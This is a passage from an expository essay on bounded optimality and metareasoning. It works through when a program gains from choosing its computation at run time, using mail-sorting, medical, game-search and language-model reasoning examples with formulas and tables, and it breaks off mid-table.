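The optimal sequence and the best single network both did best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% ahead. The two rules of thumb each worked over part of the range. The network that finishes 50% of the time matched the best single network when letters came two seconds apart or less, but fell far behind at gaps longer than five seconds. The one that finishes 90% of the time did poorly at gaps of up to three seconds and caught up at gaps longer than four.

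The 7% gain is hard to interpret because the score is a weighted sum of accuracy, rejection rate and speed, and Russell and Subramanian do not report the weights or the worth of a rejected letter. Accuracy cannot account for all of the gain. When gaps average ten seconds, a single four-second network already routes about 94% of letters correctly, so even a perfect sorter could improve on it by only about 6%. The rest must come from the weight on rejections, and Russell and Subramanian say that at slower arrival rates the sequence does better by rejecting fewer letters. An office that can easily put rejected letters through the machine again would gain less.

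A second experiment kept the average gap at 20 seconds and varied the spread around it. When the gap is always exactly 20 seconds, the deadline is known, so by Theorem 1 the sequence can have no advantage. As the spread grew, the best single network performed worse, while the sequence performed about as well as before. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a bounded agent should probably have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. A designer can provide that range without letting the program choose which one to use.

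### Sequences for other uncertain deadlines

The dynamic programme requires a deadline distribution, which a designer may not have. A fixed sequence can still offer a guarantee. Suppose that a procedure must know its time allowance before it starts and returns nothing useful if interrupted. Computer scientists call this a *contract algorithm*. Run it for one second, then start again with two, then four, then eight. The runs finish at 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds, and at any moment after the first run the longest completed one is more than a quarter of the elapsed time. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, note that no other schedule can guarantee a better factor than four. (Russell and Subramanian use the same doubling idea in "universal" programs, which suit many kinds of time pressure.)

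Cutting a program's running time to a quarter can slightly reduce the quality of its output. On the mail sorter's accuracy curve, a five-second run is only about one percentage point less accurate than a 20-second run.

*Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to choose the best sequence of such runs with or without information about the deadline. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask how much a designer can gain from that information while keeping the factor-of-four guarantee. They measure this by the ratio of the average interruption time to the average length of the longest completed run. A designer who knows the distribution of interruption times can always bring this ratio down to about 2.77 (four times the natural logarithm of 2), and for some distributions no schedule with the guarantee does better. A single predicted interruption time allows a ratio of 2 if the prediction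 is exact. But if the interruption comes just before the predicted time, the run due to finish then is lost, and the ratio rises to nearly 4.

Language models have revived the problem of uncertain deadlines, because a busy online service may want to interrupt a model's reasoning when requests pile up and still get an answer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model for this. They cut off its reasoning on mathematics problems at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, asked for an answer each time, and weighted the scores by the probability of each cutoff. The weighted score is the value formula for an uncertain deadline, applied to a trained model instead of a list of procedures. If every cutoff is equally likely, both amount to the area under a curve of quality against time.

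Their models beat those trained with a standard method at every budget, but so did models trained with a version of their method that put all the weight on the longest budget, so their other changes to training must account for part of the gain. Spreading the weight evenly helped most at small budgets, as one would expect from the formula. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises the method for keeping the same distribution of cutoffs throughout training even though the model's abilities change.

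The comparison is limited because a language model, unlike the procedures in the six theorems, can write a different line of reasoning for each question. Its score depends on the question as well as on the number of tokens.

### What the program class leaves out

Russell and Subramanian say in a footnote that their model is restricted to rules whose output quality depends on run time and not on how complex the input is. A program that inspects a letter before choosing which reader to use is not a fixed sequence, so the theorems can't show that it would do worse than one.

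The theorems also hold against self-directing programs, including those that metareason perfectly, if nothing the machine can observe changes the probability that a procedure is right or that the deadline will come at a given time. These observations include the recommendations of procedures it has already run. Under this condition, a program that bases its choices on observations is in effect choosing a sequence of procedures at random. Its value is an average of the values of fixed sequences, minus any value lost by observing, and an average cannot exceed the best of the values in it. The case for a fixed procedure is therefore strongest where inputs are alike, or differ in ways that a program cannot detect without much computation.

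The two readers do not meet that condition, because the quick reader's confidence shows whether a letter is clear or smudged. By Theorem 2, the best choice is the slow reader alone, which scores 0.85. Yet in the earlier comparison, a program that ran both readers on every letter scored 0.865 by following the quick reader on clear letters and the slow one on smudged letters. The machine in the theorems cannot do this. A designer could get around this limit by combining both readers into one black box with a quality of 0.925 and a run time of six seconds. By Theorem 2, that box would then be the best single procedure.

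The compiled control rule, which calls the slow reader only when confidence is below 0.85, also has a quality of 0.925. It takes one second on clear letters and six on smudged ones, whereas the model assumes that each procedure has a fixed run time. But the proof of Theorem 2 also holds for average run times, because the model deducts a fixed amount per second. The rule averages 3.5 seconds, which gives 0.925 − 0.035 = 0.89, so the best "single procedure" is now a program that directs its own computation. Theorem 2 gives a reason to avoid running surplus boxes, but it doesn't show whether the best box includes a decision about how much to compute.

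Self-direction can also help when every letter is equally hard to read, if the machine can detect the deadline in advance. In the three-rule example, suppose a sensor shows how far away the next letter is. By Theorem 1, the machine should run the best rule that fits the time available. It would have no answer for 20% of letters, an answer worth 0.2 for 30%, one worth 0.5 for 20%, and one worth 0.7 for 30%. The average value is 0.37 per letter, nearly 50% more than the best fixed sequence's 0.25. This policy is another compiled control rule, and it would be worth using as long as reading the sensor took less than about 1.7 seconds.

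How much a designer can lose by ruling out adaptive programs depends heavily on the problem. Some general results come from *stochastic probing*, in which a program inspects items of uncertain value and keeps the best permitted selection of the inspected items. The *adaptivity gap* is the best average result of an adaptive program divided by the best average result of a program that chooses all the items to inspect in advance.

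The gap can be modest. *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022) reports that it is at most $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, for a family of constraints that includes a simple limit on the number of inspections, and extends this bound to some other constraints. The best selection fixed in advance then earns at least 63% of what the best adaptive program earns. But *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs problems with more complicated constraints in which the gap grows with the number of items $n$, roughly as the square of log $n$, so no fixed percentage holds for problems like these.

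Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had shown "only very simple agents" and expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in a larger class. They proposed several extensions, including procedures that use one another's results and search programs that decide at each step what to examine next, if anything. An adaptivity gap overstates what such programs would gain on a real machine, because it counts the inspections but not the computation needed to choose them.

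## When does choosing at run time earn back its cost?

Subtracting the cost of choosing gives a simple test. Suppose a machine can run any of several programs on each input, and write $u(i,r)$ for the score of program $r$ on input $i$ minus the cost of running it. A designer who installs one program for every input can average at most $\max_r \mathbb{E}_i[u(i,r)]$. A perfect chooser that spends nothing on its choices averages $\mathbb{E}_i[\max_r u(i,r)]$, which is at least as much. A real chooser spends computation worth $C$ on each choice, and its wrong choices lose it $L$ per input on average. Choosing at run time therefore pays when

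$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\max_r u(i,r)\big] - \max_r \mathbb{E}_i\big[u(i,r)\big] \;>\; C + L$$

The left-hand side is the gain from fitting the computation to the input. If the same program is best on every input, the gain is zero, even if some inputs are much harder than others. The test applies to both runtime metareasoning and compiled control rules, but $C$ is usually much smaller for a compiled rule. In the mail-sorting example, the gain over running both readers on every letter was 0.025, and $C$ was 0.03 for the three-second estimate, so the metareasoning program scored 0.005 lower than running both readers.

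### An illustration with easy and hard inputs

Take some invented numbers. Half of a tool's inputs are easy and half are hard. A short run costs 1 unit of computing and scores 0.90 on easy inputs and 0.30 on hard ones. A long run costs 10 units and scores 0.92 and 0.80. At a price of 0.02 per unit, the net scores are:

| Program | Easy input | Hard input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
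| Always long | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Perfect chooser, choosing for free | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The chooser gains 0.08 over the better fixed program, enough to offset 4 units of choosing per input. Mistakes also reduce this gain. A long run on an easy input loses 0.16, and a short run on a hard one loses 0.32. If the chooser misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the inputs of each kind, it loses $0.24e$ on average, so misclassifying a third of them cancels the whole gain even if choosing takes no computation. If choosing takes 2 units, misclassifying a sixth is enough to cancel it.

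The gain from choosing at run time also depends on the price of computing. Below about 0.0022 per unit, the long run is best even on easy inputs, because its nine extra units cost less than the 0.02 they add to the score. Above about 0.056, the short run is best even on hard inputs, because the nine extra units cost more than the 0.50 they add. In both ranges there is nothing to gain by choosing. Between them, the gain rises to a peak of 0.12 at a price of about 0.029, where the two fixed programs score the same, and then falls.

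Choosing at run time is therefore better only when the cost of computation falls within a middle range. The range is narrower when choosing itself takes computation, because a higher cost per unit also raises the cost of choosing. A chooser that needs 2 units of computation beats both fixed programs only when each unit costs between 0.004 and 0.038. One that needs 4 units does so only between 0.020 and 0.029, and one that needs more than about 4.2 never does.

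The gain also depends on the share of inputs that are hard. At 0.02 per unit, it peaks at about 0.107 when a third of inputs are hard. It falls to 0.032 when only a tenth are hard, because a designer who always uses the short run is then seldom wrong.

*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reaches a related result with a model of an agent that repeatedly picks among options of unknown value and is penalized for planning. The agent's reward lies between those of a greedy policy, which takes whatever looks best now, and a full optimal plan. Its behaviour tends to be close to one or the other. If that pattern is common, partial planning may make much difference only within a small range of penalties.

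### Dividing time between planning and solving

In the illustration, choosing is a single act that takes a fixed amount of time, but a machine can often choose more carefully by taking longer. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how a machine should divide its time between deciding how to solve a problem and solving it.

Their simplest model covers only the decision when to stop. A computer is refining its advice on a treatment while the patient waits. The advice is worth $1 - e^{-kt}$ after $t$ seconds, so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and each second of delay costs $c$. Working out when to stop takes a further $t_{mm}$ seconds. The net value is

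$$u(t) = 1 - e^{-kt} - c\,(t + t_{mm})$$

It is highest when the next second adds exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}$$

With $k = 0.1$, $c = 0.04$ and $t_{mm} = 0.01$, the computer should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a value of 0.23. If the patient's condition is twice as urgent, so that $c = 0.08$, the computer should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the value falls to 0.02. Once $c$ reaches 0.1, it should not start computing.

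Suppose half the patients have the lower urgency and half the higher. The best single stopping time for all of them is 5.1 seconds, which yields 0.094 on average. Setting the time for each patient yields 0.127 before the time spent choosing is counted. The gain is 0.034, and the hundredth of a second spent on the formula reduces it by about 0.0006. Errors are a greater danger than this overhead, because a computer that misjudged the urgency of a quarter of the patients would do no better than one that always stopped at 5.1 seconds.

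Horvitz and Breese then let the machine spend $t_m$ seconds on planning, for instance by restating the problem in a form that is faster to solve. In one version, planning raises the speed of solving from $k_0$ to $k_0 + l\,t_m$, and the value after $t_e$ seconds of solving is

$$u(t_m, t_e) = 1 - \frac{1}{(k_0 + l\,t_m)^b\, t_e^{\,a}} - c\,(t_m + t_e + t_{mm})$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives the best planning time,

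$$t_m^* = \frac{1}{l}\left[\left(\frac{(bl)^{a+1}}{c\,a^a}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b+1}} - k_0\right]$$

and the best solving time is then $\frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{k_0}{l} + t_m^*\right)$. The formulas are easier to follow with all four constants $a$, $b$, $k_0$ and $l$ set to 1, so that one second of planning doubles the speed of solving and two seconds triple it. Ignoring the small cost of the formula itself, the results are:

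| Cost per second | Planning (seconds) | Solving (seconds) | Value with planning | Value without planning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 0.971 | 0.937 | 0.034 |
| 0.008 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.888 | 0.821 | 0.067 |
| 0.056 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.617 | 0.527 | 0.090 |
| 0.125 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.293 | 0.082 |

As the penalty for using time increases, the machine should plan less, and planning's share of the total should fall from 47% in the top row to 33% in the bottom row. The gain from planning first rises and then falls, as in the example of easy and hard inputs.

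Horvitz and Breese solve the equations in advance to avoid a regress of planning how long to plan. The machine then only has to put the numbers for the current problem into a formula, which takes a constant time $t_{mm}$. This works if the formula describes the problem well and its constants are known. Horvitz and Breese decide whether a planner is worth installing by averaging its gain over the problems the machine will get, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

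### A test on belief networks

Breese and Horvitz (2013) applied this approach in a real program in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, which dates from 1990 but went online much later. A belief network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with links showing which are directly related. One common method of calculating probabilities from such a network starts by grouping the quantities into clusters. Some groupings make the calculation much faster than others, but searching for a good one takes time.

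Breese and Horvitz generated random networks of 30 quantities and compared two policies. The fixed policy took the first grouping that the search method found and started calculating. The runtime policy decided every half-second whether to look for a better grouping. It compared the value of calculating at once with the expected value after another half-second of search, using statistics from many other random networks.

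The runtime policy was often more valuable than the fixed policy, especially under some heavy penalties for delay. When an answer lost value slowly, the runtime policy was slightly worse, because it usually spent an extra half-second on search that achieved little before stopping. Under deadlines the two policies did equally well, because calculation time varied so much between networks that the choice of policy hardly affected whether an answer arrived in time.

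The fixed policy was hard to beat because the first grouping was usually very good. Further search seldom helped much, and was worthwhile mainly when an improvement, though unlikely, would save valuable time. Breese and Horvitz don't report how large the differences were, so the experiment shows which conditions favour each policy but not how much a designer would gain from switching.

### When to check on a computation

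A machine can also start computing and decide later whether to continue. An *anytime algorithm* allows this because it always has an answer available and improves it with time. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, compare setting the running time in advance with checking progress during the run. Setting it in advance works well if the rate of improvement and the urgency of the answer are both predictable. Otherwise, checks let the program stop early on inputs that go well and continue on those that don't.

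Many earlier methods assumed that a check costs nothing. Hansen and Zilberstein give each one a cost $C$, because measuring the quality of the current answer may take computation. At time $t$, with an answer of quality $q$, the program decides how much longer to run, $\Delta t$, and whether to check at the end of that time or simply stop. The value of the best policy is

$$V(q,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\,\max\begin{cases} \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\; U(q',\, t+\Delta t) & \text{(then stop)} \\[4pt] \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\; V(q',\, t+\Delta t) - C & \text{(then check)} \end{cases}$$

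where $U$ is the worth of an answer of a given quality at a given time. They prove that a policy that maximises this value is optimal if the chance of further improvement depends only on the quality of the current answer.

An invented example shows how $C$ affects the policy. Suppose a search has an even chance of finding a good delivery route in each minute until it succeeds. A good route is worth 1, no route is worth 0, and each minute of computing subtracts 0.1. Without checks, the best plan is to run for three minutes, which succeeds 87.5% of the time and gives an average net value of 0.575. With free checks, the program can check every minute and stop as soon as it has a route, which takes two minutes on average and gives an average net value of 0.80.

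If each check costs $C$, checking every minute yields $0.80 - 2C$ on average, because the program makes two checks on average. This is the best policy if $C$ is below 0.10. If $C$ is between 0.10 and about 0.119, the program should check every two minutes, and above that it should run for three minutes without checking. A check can therefore be worthwhile even if it costs slightly more than a minute of computing.

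A designer can calculate the whole policy in advance and store it as a table, called a compiled control rule. At run time the program looks up the current time and quality, so it spends time on the measurement but not on reasoning about what to do next. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the simpler myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead, is also optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time, returns diminish as quality rises, and each further unit of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. The myopic rule can stop too early when improvement is slow at first and large later, as with one belief-network algorithm they mention.

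Quality can also be hard to measure. A program searching for the shortest tour of a set of cities can compute the length of its current tour, but it doesn't have the length of the shortest one to compare it with. A 260-mile tour leaves little to gain if the shortest is 250 miles, but a great deal if it is 100. A program that cannot distinguish these cases will often stop at the wrong time, which adds to $L$ even if the check itself takes little compute.

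### How many options should there be?

The computation needed to choose can grow quickly with the number of options. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has five hours to improve the delivery routes for lorries in three cities. It knows exactly how much it would save by working on each city's routes for a given time. With five hours, it saves most by spending three on one city and two on another. With six, it saves most by spending all of them on the third city, which gets no time in the five-hour plan.

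Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time in this way is *NP-complete*. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other notoriously hard problems quickly. The difficulty comes from computations that yield nothing until they have run for some time, not from uncertainty, since the company can predict every saving. If every hour on a city saves less than the hour before, the problem becomes easy. A company with three cities and a few whole hours can also try every division, so the proof matters mainly for large problems.

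The gain from choosing well may be small even when the general problem is hard. In another of their examples, a robot has time for only two of three tests on possible mining sites. Its best policy is to test for silver first, then use the result to choose between testing for gold and testing for copper. Their figures imply an expected value of about 2.28 for this policy. Always testing for silver and copper gives 2.25, so adapting the second test to the first result adds only 1.3%.

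A designer can limit the computation spent on choosing by offering only a few options. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) studied how many systems, each doing a different amount of computation, a bounded-optimal mind should have. They considered a single decision between two alternatives and a planning problem with several uncertain steps. The best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how much computation it took to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate, which resembles the distinction many psychologists draw between intuitive and deliberate thinking.

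A simple calculation suggests why a few run times can be enough. Suppose the ideal run time varies evenly across a range, and the loss from using the wrong run time grows with the square of the error. A machine with $n$ well-spaced run times then has $1/n^2$ of the loss it would have with one. Two run times capture 75% of the possible gain, three capture 89%, and ten capture 99%. If the possible gain is 0.08 and each additional option adds a fixed overhead to choosing, two run times are best when that overhead is between about 0.011 and 0.06, and one is best when it is higher.

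Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) argue in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* that choosing between systems has a cost even if the mind does it by habit. A learner has to try each system to find out where it works, and having more systems means making more poor choices along the way. For a machine, those poor choices would happen mainly in training.

### Measured gains in game search

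Researchers can measure the gain directly in game-playing programs by comparing different ways of using the same thinking time over thousands of games. Baier and Winands (2015) did this for five board games in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by playing out many simulated games from the current position, giving more simulations to moves that have done well so far. In their versions, the program then plays the move with the most simulations.

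Their most successful method, STOP, ends a search early when the second-placed move is unlikely to catch up. If $n$ simulations have taken $t_{\text{spent}}$ seconds and $t_{\text{left}}$ seconds remain of the planned time, the program stops when

$$n \cdot \frac{t_{\text{left}}}{t_{\text{spent}}} \cdot p \;<\; v_1 - v_2$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the numbers of simulations for the two leading moves, and $p$ is the estimated share of the remaining simulations that will go to the second. For Go, Baier and Winands set $p$ to 0.4. If a search has run 1,000 simulations and has time for 850 more, it stops when the leading move is more than 340 simulations ahead. The program also plans longer searches from the start, because many are likely to stop early.

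STOP comes close to runtime metareasoning because the program estimates during each search whether more computation could change its move. It doesn't calculate the value of a better move or weigh it against the value of time later in the game. Instead, it uses two constants that Baier and Winands tuned beforehand. During the search it only compares a few counts, so $C$ is close to zero.

With 30 seconds for all its moves on a 13×13 Go board, the program with STOP won 39.1% of games against the established program GNU Go. A version that spent a fixed 425 milliseconds on every move, also about 30 seconds a game, won 27.6%. The fixed version needed 650 milliseconds a move to win as often as the program with STOP, which came to 49 seconds a game, or 63% more time.

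Some of this gain comes from spending more time early in the game, which a program can do without judging individual positions. To separate this effect from that of judging positions, Baier and Winands recorded the average time STOP spent at each stage of a game and built a player that followed the same schedule regardless of the position. In Go, programs were measured by their percentage of wins against GNU Go, and the baseline divides the remaining time by the expected number of remaining moves. In the other four games, each program played against a baseline of this kind, so 50% means no improvement.

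| Game | Baseline | Schedule copied from STOP | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (13×13) | 25.5% | 32.8% | 39.1% |
| Connect-4 | 50% | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| Breakthrough | 50% | 47.2% | 58.2% |
| Othello | 50% | 50.4% | 54.8% |
| Catch the Lion | 50% | 49.3% | 60.4% |

The schedule captured about half of the gain in Go and a third in Connect-4, but none in the other three games. A schedule suits Connect-4 because thinking time late in the game makes little difference. A player that cut its thinking time by 90% near the end still won 49% of games against one that did not. In Catch the Lion, a small relative of Japanese chess, the same cut reduced the win rate to 31%.

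Not every method benefits from adjusting search time to the position. One method extended the search when the program seemed to be losing. This helped in Go and Connect-4, but a schedule with the same average times did about as well, so responding to the position added no measurable benefit. Another method used the first 100 milliseconds of each search in Go to estimate how critical the position was, then set the remaining time to match. It won 27.3% of games, while a version that used the average criticality for that stage of the game, calculated in advance, won 31.7%. Baier and Winands suggest that 100 milliseconds of data may have been too noisy. If so, errors in the estimates outweighed the benefit of tailoring them to each position.

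These experiments measure the value of moving time from one decision to another under a fixed total, but someone who pays for computing by the second may prefer not to spend the saved time at all. Baier and Winands also tried a safe version of STOP, which ends a search only when no other move can overtake the leader in the time left. In the four smaller games, it saved 23% to 32% of the planned search time per move. It won no more games than the baseline in Connect-4, Catch the Lion or Go, largely because it shifted the saved time to the endgame. If the owner left that time unused instead, the program would still play the move that the full search would have chosen.

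## Can decisions about computation be made in advance?

The STOP rule takes almost no time during a game because Baier and Winands chose its form and tuned its constants beforehand. Designers can do the same with many other metareasoning methods. Settling more in advance reduces the time each choice takes at run time, which makes it easier for a self-directing program to beat a fixed one.

### From a fixed budget to full metareasoning

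Here are five ways to build the mail sorter, starting with the one that leaves least to run time:

| Design | What the designers settle | What the machine does with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The amount of computation | Runs the slow reader once |
| Fixed sequence | The procedures and their order | Runs the quick reader, then the slow one, until the next letter arrives |
| Compiled control rule | Which features call for which computation | Runs the slow reader if the quick reader's confidence is below 0.85 |
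| Runtime estimate | A method for estimating the value of one more computation | Estimates what the slow reader would add for this letter, then runs it or stops |
| Full metareasoning | The goal and the available computations | Searches for the best complete plan of readings for this letter, including what to do after each result |

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) give a medical example of a runtime estimate in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once. If the trouble is mild, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a belief network of 37 quantities, and recommends the ventilator if the probability is above a threshold. If using a ventilator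 unnecessarily does a quarter as much harm as withholding one she needs, the threshold is 0.2.

On the computer they used, the full calculation has 144 parts of about 12 seconds each, nearly half an hour in all. While it runs, the program keeps upper and lower limits on the probability, and the gap between them typically halves about every 36 seconds. The program repeatedly estimates the value of another stretch of computing, minus the harm from delay, and acts when the result is no longer positive. If the full calculation would give 0.7, for example, the lower limit must already be above 0.2 after 36 seconds, because the gap is then just under 0.5. More computing cannot change the recommendation after that point.

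In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the bounds could determine the decision well before the calculation finished. A fixed time limit could also take advantage of this, since the gap between the bounds has narrowed to about 0.09 after two minutes. The runtime estimate is most useful if patients differ in urgency or in how close they are to the threshold.

### Reasoning about reasoning

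Estimating the value of computation also takes computation, which leads to the regress that Good's type II rationality faces. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, state this regress formally. A perfectly rational agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest utility $U(\pi)$. A metareasoning agent also counts the cost $C(\pi)$ of evaluating the policy, so it solves

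$$\max_{\pi}\,\big\{U(\pi) - C(\pi)\big\}$$

If $U'(\pi)$ denotes the quantity in braces, the agent now has to maximise $U'$, a problem of the same form as the first. Evaluating $U'$ has its own cost, $C'(\pi)$, which the formula leaves out. Adding that cost creates a new problem with another missing cost, and each problem is typically harder than the one before it. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot fully account for its own deliberation. It can still use metareasoning, but metareasoning cannot define how a limited agent should behave.

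Their own solution models an agent that tries to maximise $U$ and runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee. To an observer, its choice looks like a deliberate compromise between maximising utility and limiting computation, although the agent never weighed the two. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress "Hamlet's problem" and deals with it more simply, by accepting that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal.

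Bounded optimality avoids the regress by scoring whole programs. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ accounts for the time that program $l$ spends at every level, so a program with three levels of metareasoning is scored in the same way as any other candidate.

In the earlier sorter comparison, the program with the three-second estimate averaged 0.860. Suppose a designer adds a half-second check that skips the estimate when the quick reader is confident. A clear letter then scores 0.935 and a smudged one 0.805, for an average of 0.870, so the extra level improves the program. A further half-second check that changed no decisions would lower the average to 0.865. The designer can choose how many levels to include by comparing these averages, without a theory of how many a program should have. Here the best choice is to drop the estimate altogether, because the compiled rule scores 0.890.

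This answer works only for someone who judges a program over many inputs. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how an agent with Good's type II rationality could justify anything but the best possible sequence of computations for the decision it faces. A designer can justify a cruder method because it only has to do well on average.

### Does the designer inherit the problem?

An obvious objection is that the regress has only moved to the design stage. The designer still has to search for the best program, which takes computation, and decide when to stop.

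Even if finding a rule in advance takes a lot of computing, the designer does it only once, while a machine that decides at runtime must compute an estimate for every input. Suppose that finding the 0.85 threshold takes a full day of computing, or 86,400 seconds. The runtime estimate takes three seconds per letter, so using the threshold instead saves that much computing after 28,800 letters, or 80 hours if a letter arrives every ten seconds. The designer can also settle for a good program without proving that it is the best. Bounded optimality is a standard for comparing programs, and people can use it without ever fully meeting it.

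The reply is weaker for a machine that faces few inputs, or whose inputs have little in common, because the design work can be reused less. It also assumes that the designer's search is feasible, which Conitzer and Sandholm give reasons to doubt. In one of their problems, an agent must choose which options to evaluate in a limited time. Finding even the best first step is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of dividing time between cities, even if each option allows only one simple test. In another, the agent chooses tests to work out which situation it is in. The general form of this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These results apply whether the designer looks for an exact solution in advance or the machine looks for one at run time, although the designer usually has longer to look for an approximation.

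Zilberstein accepts that a bounded-optimal program need not do any metareasoning, but he objects that designers can seldom find such a program outside simple cases. He prefers to start with a particular reasoner, such as an anytime algorithm with known statistics on how fast its answers improve, and look for the best way to control it.

This limits what the designer can gain. The best control of the sorter's two readers scores 0.890. A redesigned reader that took two seconds and was right 92% of the time would score 0.90, but improving the control of the old readers could never produce it. If the controller's own computing time counts towards the score, Zilberstein's optimum is the bounded-optimal program within a smaller class of programs, which all contain the same reasoner and differ only in their controller.

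The dispute is therefore about how much of the program the designer should try to optimise, and does not bear directly on what the machine should do at run time. Zilberstein and Hansen's policy for checking an anytime algorithm optimally controls a given reasoner, but it is also a compiled control rule.

### Compiling metareasoning

*Compilation* here means replacing a slow calculation with a faster one that gives the same or nearly the same results. Russell worked on it with Eric Wefald in the late 1980s. According to Russell and Subramanian, this work produced a general method for precompiling parts of metareasoning, so that a program can quickly estimate at run time how a single computation would affect the action it intends to take. A chess programmer might measure beforehand how much one more step of search tends to change the estimated value of a move. During a game, the program would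 use the stored figure to judge whether another step is likely to change its choice.

In *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, Russell (1989) applied the idea to whole agents. He sorted knowledge into classes, from fully declarative (stated as facts that the agent must reason from) to fully compiled. He then combined these classes into *execution architectures*, or ways of using knowledge to reach a decision. According to Furcy's (1999) summary, Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) describes four of them. In the uncompiled architecture, the agent combines several kinds of knowledge to work out which action has the highest expected utility. At the other extreme, the agent matches what it senses directly to a rule that names an action.

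An uncompiled sorter would use the accuracy of both readers, the value of a correct routing and the price of a second of running time to calculate whether to run the slow reader. The fully compiled sorter has only the 0.85 threshold, so it cannot recalculate if one of those figures changes.

According to Furcy, Russell and Wefald's main claim is that a bounded-optimal agent should use all four architectures, rather than rely on compilation alone, to choose both actions and computations. They argued that this lets it learn as fast as possible in complex domains where some parts are more regular than others. They also held that metalevel knowledge is knowledge about how the object-level procedure behaves, not a special kind of knowledge, so the same methods can compile it.

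A compiled rule with many conditions takes up memory, and matching it to the situation takes time. One remedy in Furcy's summary is to compile only approximately. A rough rule supplies a quick default, and a more precise one overrides it if there is time.

Horvitz's medical program already used much compilation. Horvitz and colleagues measured in advance how fast the limits on a probability narrow. They also assumed that the final probability was equally likely to lie anywhere between the limits, and from this they derived formulas for the value of continuing to compute. At run time the program fills in the current limits, the values of the four possible outcomes, the speed at which the limits narrow and the loss from delay. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates could still add significant overhead, and suggested working out the whole control strategy offline where the overhead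 used up most of the benefit.

Horvitz pursued the subject in another 1989 paper, *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions Under Bounded Resources*. On his web page *Bounded optimality*, he describes the paper as covering the role of compilation in bounded-optimal designs and the value of compiling only part of a decision. The page also lists his later work on "continual computation", in which a system uses idle time to prepare for problems it may face next. Such a system does some of its compiling after release, between inputs.

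The most complete form of compilation treats metareasoning as a problem to solve in advance. *Learning to select computations* describes it as a *metalevel Markov decision process*, in which the state is what the program currently believes. At each step, the program either runs a computation, which has a cost and changes its beliefs, or stops and earns the expected value of the action that now looks best. Solving the process produces a policy that gives the next step for every state. The sorter that took readings until one bin was four ahead followed a policy of this general kind, with the size of the lead as its state. A designer who can solve the process, even approximately, can install the policy as a compiled control rule.

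### Rules that come from training

Training can produce such a rule without anyone writing it down. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation. The models answered questions after writing a *chain of thought*, a passage of intermediate reasoning. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a chain $z$ earned

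$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after the chain, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it does so without one. The benefit of reasoning is the difference between their logarithms. The chain is $l(z)$ tokens long, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token, which De Sabbata and colleagues set at 0.1.

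De Sabbata and colleagues call their training method RaM. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains for every question, and they trained the original model to imitate the chains that scored above the average for that question. They used up to 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

The selection step makes RaM less like a value-of-computation test than the formula suggests. The term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which of them score above average. Training therefore compares chains with one another, and compares reasoning with an immediate answer only if the model happens to write an almost empty chain. The penalty on length is also steep, since a chain that is 50 tokens shorter than another can make the correct answer 148 times less likely and still earn the same reward. Where answers can be checked, however,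 the trainers can discard chains that lead to a wrong one.

The comparison method, STaR, also trains a model on its own chains of thought, but selects those that reach the correct answer, regardless of length. The table gives the results for two sizes of Meta's Llama model. Easy questions are those the model could answer without a chain of thought before training.

| Model and method | Accuracy score | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
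|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, STaR | 47.4 | 195 | 128 |
| 3 billion parameters, RaM | 50.1 | 145 | 72 |
| 8 billion parameters, STaR | 61.9 | 202 | 130 |
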